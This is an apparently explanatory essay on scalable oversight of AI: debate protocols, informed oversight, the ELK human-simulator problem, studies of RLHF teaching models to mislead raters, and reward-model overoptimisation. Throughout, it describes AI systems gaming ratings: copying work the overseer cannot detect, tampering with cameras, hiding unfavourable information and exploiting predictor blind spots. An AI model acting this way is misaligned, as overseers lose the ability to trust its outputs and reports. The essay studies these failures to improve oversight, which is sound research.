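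Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. This is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho=4$, however many studies there are. The protocol makes rewards $\rho$ times larger in each successive round. To deny the majority, Bob would have to shift his probability for each favourable study by 0.25. He would lose four times as much reward per point, so moving the lie down a level would not reduce his loss. In the argument with ten essential subclaims, he could shift each probability by only 0.1, which would cut his loss by more than half even at four times the rate.

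The theorem also assumes that the question has a checkable proof of the right answer, which breaks down over $d$ levels into things a human can judge. In addition, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up. If these conditions and stability hold on nearly all questions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all of them, whatever Bob does. For any other strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

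$$\frac{\text{the share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. Her best strategy is therefore to answer almost every question correctly. If an argument is correct but unstable, the protocol may reject it. Stability matters for usefulness, while the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff holds without it.

An early version of the paper mistakenly defined stability in this theorem using conditional probabilities. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Three of the six current contributors, who joined after the first version, found and fixed the error.

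### How efficient is Bob?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Bob's probabilities to be *indistinguishable* from the truth by Alice. They consider tests $t$, simple calculations that may consult Alice, which take a question $x$, a possible answer $z$ and Bob's probability $p$. On average over questions, each test must give nearly the same result whether $z$ is the true answer or a random answer drawn with Bob's probability:

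$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[t(x,Y,p)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[t(x,z,p)\big]\Big|<\delta.$$

For a single yes-or-no claim, this is epistemic efficiency with a small tolerance. Take any correction $f$ that Alice could compute and let $t(x,z,p)=f(x,p)\,z$. The first average is then $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ and the second is $\mathbb{E}[fp]$, so the requirement becomes

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,p)\,(Y-p)\big]\big|<\delta.$$

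This is the earlier condition with "less than $\delta$" in place of "equal to zero". Every test of a yes-or-no claim reduces to this form, since any part of the test that doesn't depend on the answer cancels out. For several subclaims at once, indistinguishability is a stronger condition, because it also covers how the answers are correlated.

The target is also close to considered judgement. In this theory, the true answer to a subclaim is the one we would get if people judged every smallest piece of the argument and someone combined the results correctly. Nobody carries out that process in full, and Bob has to predict its result.

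But Bob is efficient only relative to one particular Alice. The proof fixes her strategy and then shows that a suitable Bob exists, so if she learns a new strategy, he may have to change too. Bob can also fail badly on rare questions, as Predict() could. And the proof doesn't provide a way to find him, because it builds him by repeatedly correcting any errors Alice can detect, which requires already knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that ordinary training, with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, will produce something similar, but they haven't tested this.

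The bound on Bob's size is also very large. Suppose $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, and developers want $\eta$ to be 1% of an honest Alice's payoff. That payoff is $1/4^4=1/256$, so $\eta$ is 1/25,600. The bound grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is about 655 million. It also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims this factor is over a billion. Because the bound is an upper limit, a trained Bob might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

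### Sampling instead of estimating

A follow-up paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), replaces Bob's estimates with two simpler tasks. He checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, and she loses if it is. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

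Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. She must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has a better than one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she says that only 50 papers support her claim, a single false entry could mean that she has no majority. Bob would then have to check all 50, so the protocol rejects her argument as too sensitive.

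Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ this is 1/64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time. Checking the whole argument could mean judging $99^3$ items, nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each question separately and doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgement is through queries.

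So debate doesn't need an efficient estimator for these problems, but it does need many human verdicts, one at the end of each debate. Giving 190 verdicts on a single claim would take much of an overseer's month, so developers would be tempted to predict those verdicts as well. The proofs assume that the final questions always get the right answer. With a predictor that was wrong at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about two of her 190 debates, while a dishonest Alice who faced the minimum chance of exposure would lose about five. Developers could tell the two apart by running more debates.

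Running more debates would not help against an error that Alice can foresee. She decides how to break up her argument, so if she knows that the predictor accepts any claim with a citation attached, she can make every branch end in such a claim. The predictor at the end of the debate would therefore have to be efficient relative to her.

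## Is predicting the overseer enough when the AI knows more than she does?

Even a predictor that Alice couldn't exploit would only predict what a person concludes, and the person can be wrong. Let $U$ be the real worth of an action by the standard the overseer is trying to apply, $B$ her verdict on it, and $p$ the model's prediction of her verdict. The gap between the action's worth and the prediction then has two parts:

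$$U-p=(U-B)+(B-p).$$

The last term, $B-p$, is the residual. The other, $U-B$, is the overseer's own mistake, or *oversight error*.

Suppose the foundation's AI writes a report with a statistical flaw in its appendix, which makes the report worth 2 out of 10. The overseer would miss the flaw and give it 9, and the model predicts 9. The residual is zero, but the oversight error is −7. Other combinations are possible:

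| Report | Worth $U$ | Verdict $B$ | Prediction $p$ | Oversight error $U-B$ | Residual $B-p$ | Total $U-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed; she would miss the flaw, as predicted | 2 | 9 | 9 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Flawed; she would catch the flaw, contrary to the prediction | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Flawed; she would miss the flaw, but the prediction is middling | 2 | 9 | 6 | −7 | +3 | −4 |

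Better prediction of the overseer's judgement can make oversight worse when she is mistaken. For the report with the middling prediction, if developers retrain the model to predict 9, they will remove the residual of +3, which looks like a fault in the predictor, but they will also move the prediction further from the report's worth.

Predicting her considered judgement instead of her quick one would reduce the oversight error. If she would lower her rating to 4 after a week with the report, the error would shrink from −7 to −2. It may never reach zero if the AI knows something about the report that she wouldn't discover in a week of study.

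### When the highest rating goes to the best action

*Informed oversight* is the problem of judging an agent's action well when the agent knows things about the action that the overseer does not. In *Informed oversight* (Arbital, 2016), Jessica Taylor states the problem in terms of efficiency. An agent $A$ chooses an action $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$ from its overseer, who wants it to try to maximise $U(y)$. According to Taylor, if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, then maximising $B(y)$ is equivalent to maximising $U(y)$ from $A$'s point of view.

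The derivation is short. Let $\mathbb{E}_A$ be the average given everything $A$ knows when it chooses. Efficiency means that $A$ cannot foresee the direction of the overseer's error for any action it might take:

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[U(y)-B(y)\big]=0,\quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}_A\big[B(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_A\big[U(y)\big]\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Every action's expected reward then equals its expected worth, so the action that maximises one also maximises the other. An overseer who rates every action two points too high would do no harm either, because adding two points to every reward doesn't change how the actions rank.

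The overseer can also make large mistakes without leading the AI to choose the worse answer, provided the AI can't predict their direction. Suppose the AI can write a careful draft worth 7 or a flawed one worth 2. If her rating of each draft is equally likely to be three points too high or three points too low, the AI expects average ratings of 7 and 2, so it writes the careful draft. But if it knows that she skips appendices and will give the flawed draft 9, it gets a higher rating by writing that one.

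When developers replace her ratings with predictions, the reward becomes $p(y)$ and the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_A[U-p]=\mathbb{E}_A[U-B]+\mathbb{E}_A[B-p]=0.$$

A predictor of the overseer's verdicts that is efficient relative to the AI makes the last term zero, but it does not change $\mathbb{E}_A[U-B]$, the overseer's mistakes that the AI can foresee.

### Smarter, but missing one fact

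Taylor warns that making the overseer smarter than the AI, perhaps by giving her a team of helpers, may not be enough, because the AI may have thoughts while choosing its action that she never has. Christiano discusses the same problem under the name *adequate oversight*.

A model with two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same beliefs shows what the overseer needs. Let $I_A$ be the AI's information and $I_B$ hers, and suppose she gives each action her best estimate of its worth, $B=\mathbb{E}[U\mid I_B]$. If her information includes everything the AI knows, then

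$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid I_A]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[U\mid I_B]\mid I_A\big]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid I_A].$$

The AI's best guess about the overseer's rating is the same as its own estimate of the action's worth, so her rating is efficient relative to the AI. This equality depends on her knowing everything the AI knows about the action. If she lacks even one relevant fact that the AI has, knowing other facts that it doesn't won't make up for the gap.

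Christiano's example is plagiarism. Suppose an AI has to produce pictures, each worth 10 if original and 0 if copied. One picture in ten is a copy, and the overseer can't tell which, so she gives every picture 9. Her ratings are right on average, and nobody who sees only the pictures could improve on them. But the AI knows that she overrates each copy by 9 points and underrates each original by 1. Since copies and originals earn the same reward, it has no reason to do original work, and if copying is easier, it will copy more.

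The overseer in this example may be a much better artist than the AI. But the AI needs only one obscure source to copy from, while she would have to compare its picture with everything it might have seen to rule out copying. If the AI looked up the source while working, she could find the source in a log. Copying would be much harder for her to detect if the AI had memorised the source during training.

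Taylor gives examples from cryptography, using a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the AI has to output a string that it got by applying the function to a short input beginning with 111. The overseer can't tell from the string alone whether it did so, but the AI can prove it by showing her the input. If she instead wants a string that did *not* come from any such input, an honest AI could choose one at random, but it has no simple way to prove that it did. Hidden messages in pictures pose the same problem. An overseer who can't detect them has to score pictures the same way whether or not they contain messages, so she either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward pictures without them.

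A commenter on Taylor's page points out that it is easy to get an AI to justify a good action when there is a short proof that the action is good. In other cases, the only short proof shows that the action is wrong. Most realistic actions have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs some way to get the AI to reveal the arguments against its own proposal.

### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a model that predicts human judgement perfectly but is the kind they want to avoid. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, another model predicts how people would rate that footage, and the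 system carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People would approve of the footage, so the predicted approval is accurate even though the diamond is gone. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an AI failing to find a way around the cameras.

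The model predicting the footage must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what a disabled camera would show. Developers could try to extract this knowledge by training a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it answers honestly in harder ones.

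Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the model's picture of what is happening into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both answer correctly in simple situations, so the training data cannot distinguish them. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

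Errors in the training data lead ordinary training to favour a human simulator over a direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 100 wrong. A perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator contradicts 100 of them. The simulator's prediction error is zero on every question, so no observer could foresee a mistake in its predictions of human belief, and it is epistemically efficient relative to everyone. All of its failures come from oversight error, which better prediction can't remove.

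One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without revealing what the model knows.

The SmartVault argument deals with the worst case. Christiano and colleagues assume that the model and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*, diagrams of variables and their probabilistic dependencies. They agree that real models are messier, but they want a method that works in any plausible case, including this one. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, because the model must already understand the situation to predict the footage. They show that good performance on human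 labels doesn't guarantee honesty, but they don't estimate how often training would go wrong.

### What would an adequate overseer have to know?

Christiano tried to answer this question in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares a question-answering system $A$, such as the overseer and her helpers, with a computation $C$, such as the AI they oversee. People can find out what $A$ believes by asking it. $C$ may never state its beliefs, so he attributes to it every belief that someone could reasonably infer from its workings or behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves might imply that it expects Black to win after a certain exchange.

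He needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. He can't require it to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact will almost certainly shift some of a reasoner's other estimates in the wrong direction. Instead he takes the point of view of a third party, such as a developer, whose expectations he writes as $\mathbb{E}$. Beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ *dominate* beliefs $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

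$$\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

Suppose the overseer's team gives the diamond a 95% chance of being in the vault, and the AI's calculations imply only 5%. If the team's beliefs dominate the AI's, a developer who learns both numbers should still put the chance at 95%. This would make sense only if the team had already understood why the AI's number was so low and found a good reason to disagree.

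Rearranging the equation gives $\mathbb{E}[X-\mathbb{E}^1[X]\mid\Phi]=0$. This is the efficiency condition from the developer's point of view, where a correction may use the AI's beliefs, among other things. A system *epistemically dominates* a computation $C$ if its stated answers dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to $C$. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if the overseer designed for each computation epistemically dominates that computation.

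In the comments, Christiano describes an AI whose proposal exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as overlooking a certain kind of consequence. An overseer who epistemically dominates the AI would also know about the flaw. Another commenter connects this example with Yudkowsky's concept of epistemic efficiency. The AI could still fool such an overseer by luck, if it relied on an assumption that she reasonably considered silly but that turned out to be true.

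Universality depends on who is assessing it. Christiano says a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he thinks she knows everything he knows. If developers know no chemistry, they might reasonably consider their overseer universal even though a chemist could foresee a disaster. He regards this dependence as a weakness of the definition and hopes a better one will remove it.

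Christiano worries most about computations that work well for reasons nobody understands. One example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers and reading off one entry. The overseer could learn from experience to trust its forecasts. To dominate it, she would also have to work out what the other rows and columns represent and what they imply about the world. He thinks this may be feasible in principle, but doesn't think any of the practical designs he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms.

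### Does training on ratings mislead the raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to all three quantities, $U$, $B$ and $p$, on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The known answers provided $U$, human evaluators provided $B$, and the automatic reward used in training served as $p$.

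For the story questions, the researchers trained a version of Llama 2, a small language model from Meta, with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

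The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per story question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
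|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions they failed can't explain the figures. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. After RLHF, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote less readable code. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with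 58.3% for an earlier program that people found easier to fault. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models for the story questions never saw the stories, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The code also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The model being trained could do little but guess and make its guess sound convincing.

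Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they reintroduced the missing-information fault but kept the newer model, it learned to do little better than guess, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

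A version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies with less computing power than a leading laboratory also shorten inputs. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long source. A reader objects that the original paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention these conditions.

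The critics have the better case on the story questions. The paper's figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, at least when developers give their models enough information to find the right answer. The original experiment also provides little evidence about an AI that knows more than its overseer, because the model usually didn't know the answer either. But the critics repaired only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They measured $U$ and $p$ but not $B$, so they can't tell whether people became easier to fool. The programming result is more credible. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

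They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and that optimising for predicted preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

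*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several tasks. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). These results suggest that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but they are weaker evidence than a test of whether readers accept wrong answers, because misleading language doesn't always produce false beliefs.

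### Helping the overseer find out

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or she can reject everything she doesn't understand and give up many useful ideas. Neither choice is attractive, so researchers have looked for ways to improve her understanding.

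The overseer could have AI helpers that check calculations and criticise the proposal, or that debate its merits in front of her. This should reduce ordinary mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors that don't resemble human mistakes, so her experience of reviewing colleagues may not help her find them. The helpers may also be unable to explain everything the AI has learned. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difficult case as one where training can build understanding that people could not reach through comprehensible scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

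The AI could instead explain its own actions. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding it with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this gives the AI a reason to hide information that would lower its rating. Suppose a flawed draft would get 9 without an explanation. If a full explanation lowers the rating to 2 and adds a bonus of 5, the AI gets 7 instead of 9. It may also prefer actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good.

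Saunders suggests that the overseer should rate the draft before she reads the explanation and reward only information that is new to her. The first time the AI reveals a trick, it gets a rating of 9 plus a bonus of 5, or 14. She now knows the trick, so the next draft that uses it gets 2 and no bonus, which is less than the 7 an honest draft gets. Each explanation has to teach her to recognise a whole class of tricks, or the AI can repeat the same deception with small changes. Saunders also warns that an AI may learn to deceive her long before it learns to explain how, and would behave unsafely until then. If the foundation used this method, it shouldn't fund the drafts that earn 14, because they rely on tricks.

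His other proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on advice that occasionally exposes what the AI is hiding. It assumes that the overseer can specify a set of possible advice that always includes at least one revealing piece. If she picked at random from 1,000 pieces and only one would expose a copied picture, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 points to deter an AI that gained 2 points by copying. The AI would also have to understand that it faced this penalty, and Saunders acknowledges that the problem of estimating the chance of detection remains unsolved.

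Taylor considers letting the overseer see the AI's thought processes as well as its action. If the overseer could use all the information in them, she would satisfy the condition in the two-Bayesian model. But to do that, she would have to understand how the AI represents what it knows. Taylor would prefer a solution that doesn't depend so heavily on the AI's design.

Wen and colleagues tested a simple kind of transparency, a *probe* meant to detect bad outputs from a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them on a certain cue. On the model that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF, their probe did little better than chance. They take this as a sign that misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally may differ from the planted kind. Alternatively, their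 small model may have had no internal representation that its output was wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

An AI can deceive its overseer without thinking about deception. Training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to high ratings, including reasoning that triggers a blind spot in the overseer. She could read all of the AI's thoughts and find no plan to fool her, because training can reinforce such reasoning without the AI ever noticing the blind spot.

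## What happens when an AI searches for the actions the predictor rates highest?

A predictor can be accurate on typical drafts and inaccurate on the drafts an AI picks because they score well. The foundation's AI might write 100 versions of a proposal and submit only the one with the highest predicted rating. Training the AI on predicted ratings has a similar effect. Either way, the AI is more likely to submit drafts that the predictor overrates than drafts it underrates.

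### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. With three equally good options and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is smaller when one option is clearly better. If the true values are 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.54. The paper originally gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

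Suppose the overseer's true ratings of 100 drafts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's raw score for each draft is the true rating plus an independent error from the same distribution. Variances add, so the raw scores have variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top raw score averages about $1.41\times2.51\approx3.5$.

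The true ratings and the errors vary equally, so on average half of any score is error. For a raw score $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true rating}\mid s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

The winning draft's true rating therefore averages only about 1.8. A predictor that halves every raw score will give the winner about 1.8, and the selection won't bias that estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction.

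Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the foundation will submit the same draft as before. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, argues that the choice may be perfectly good even though the naive forecast of its value is wrong. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A raw score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a raw score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second draft is the better choice.

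Shrinking the scores can't recover the quality lost to noise. The best of the 100 drafts has a true rating of about 2.5 on average, while the draft the foundation picks averages 1.8. To do better, the foundation needs a predictor with more information about the drafts.

### Which predictions survive selection?

The AI selects drafts by their raw scores, and drafts with a score of 1 have an average true rating of only 0.5. The scores look unbiased when drafts are grouped by true rating instead, since drafts with a true rating of 1 have an average score of 1. A predictor's ratings stay unbiased after selection if its errors average zero among drafts with the same prediction and, more generally, given everything that influences the choice.

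Let $I$ be all the information the predictor has, $Y_i$ the overseer's rating of draft $i$, and $p_i=\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid I]$ the prediction. Suppose the AI chooses a draft $J$ using only $I$, perhaps with some randomness, and let $\pi_i$ be its probability of choosing draft $i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_J\mid I]=\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid I]=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i=\mathbb{E}[p_J\mid I].$$

The chosen draft's residual averages zero whether the AI compares ten drafts or ten million. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this identity in a proof about reward models.

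The identity fails if the AI's choice depends on information the predictor lacks, which is the predictor's version of the informed oversight problem. Suppose the overseer approved 80% of the polished drafts in the foundation's records, because applicants who polished their prose had usually checked their figures too. The predictor correctly learns to give polished drafts a 0.8 probability of approval. But an AI can polish a draft without checking the figures, and the overseer might approve only 30% of such drafts. The predictor will still give them 0.8, an error the AI could foresee because it skipped the check.

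The identity also fails if the predictor is right only on average. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. In terms of the foundation, suppose that 49% of the AI's drafts are good, 49% are mediocre and 2% contain a trick that inflates the score. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the AI's usual drafts, scores and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, so the scores look informative. But the trick gets the highest score of all. If the AI writes $n$ drafts and submits the one with the highest score, a little selection helps and a lot does harm:

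| Drafts compared | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner uses the trick | Average acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 87% | 0.47 |

An observer who recognised the trick could predict the error. But correcting the trick's score from 0.64 to 0.4 would change the average score by less than 0.005, so the error is easy to overlook in ordinary testing.

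### Experiments with a "gold" model

*Overoptimisation* means selecting so hard for a predicted score that the score from real judgement stops rising or starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They could then select for a small model's score and check how the gold model scored the results.

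They selected answers in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the system had moved from the original model's behaviour by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the new system's answers, where $q$ is an answer's probability under the new system and $p$ is its probability under the original model. For best-of-n it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 when $n=100$.

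In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gains at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the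 starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models were more robust, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had a similar gap between predicted and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may no longer hold once models can do so.

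The optimiser's curse alone can't explain the fall. In the earlier example, searching through 10,000 drafts instead of 100 would raise the winner's true rating from about 1.8 to 2.7. The predicted score would be increasingly inflated, but the true rating would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

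It is less clear how far these results apply to people. A gold model is consistent and never gets tired, and it may share errors with the smaller reward models trained on its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

### How much selection can the data support?

Later work has found similar curves and begun to explain them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so developers who find the peak don't need to look for a second one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way as they move further from the original model.

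Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on both the number of human comparisons, $M$, and the allowed divergence, $K$. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. If the predictor is a true conditional expectation, as in the proof, the real reward then levels off because the residual of whatever the AI selects still averages zero. With a worse predictor, the extra freedom may let the AI exploit prediction errors.

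Tests of the dependence on $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score that selection could reach at each number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

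That growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4, so a foundation that collects 500 times as many verdicts shouldn't expect to search 500 times as hard. But Aouad and colleagues used neither human raters nor reinforcement learning, and leave both for future work.

### When a rare error is enormous

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, to keep the AI close to behaviour that the reward model can score accurately. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

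Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original AI writes answers with a score above $t$ with probability $q$. The trained AI writes them with a larger probability $a$ and otherwise behaves as before. When $a$ is small, the divergence is approximately

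$$a\log\frac{a}{q}.$$

If $a=10/t$, these answers add at least about 10 points to the average score. With heavy-tailed errors, $q$ might be $1/t^2$. With normal errors, it is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is far smaller. The cost of the same 10 points is then very different:

| Score threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it after training | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors | Divergence, normal errors |
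|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | about 5 million |

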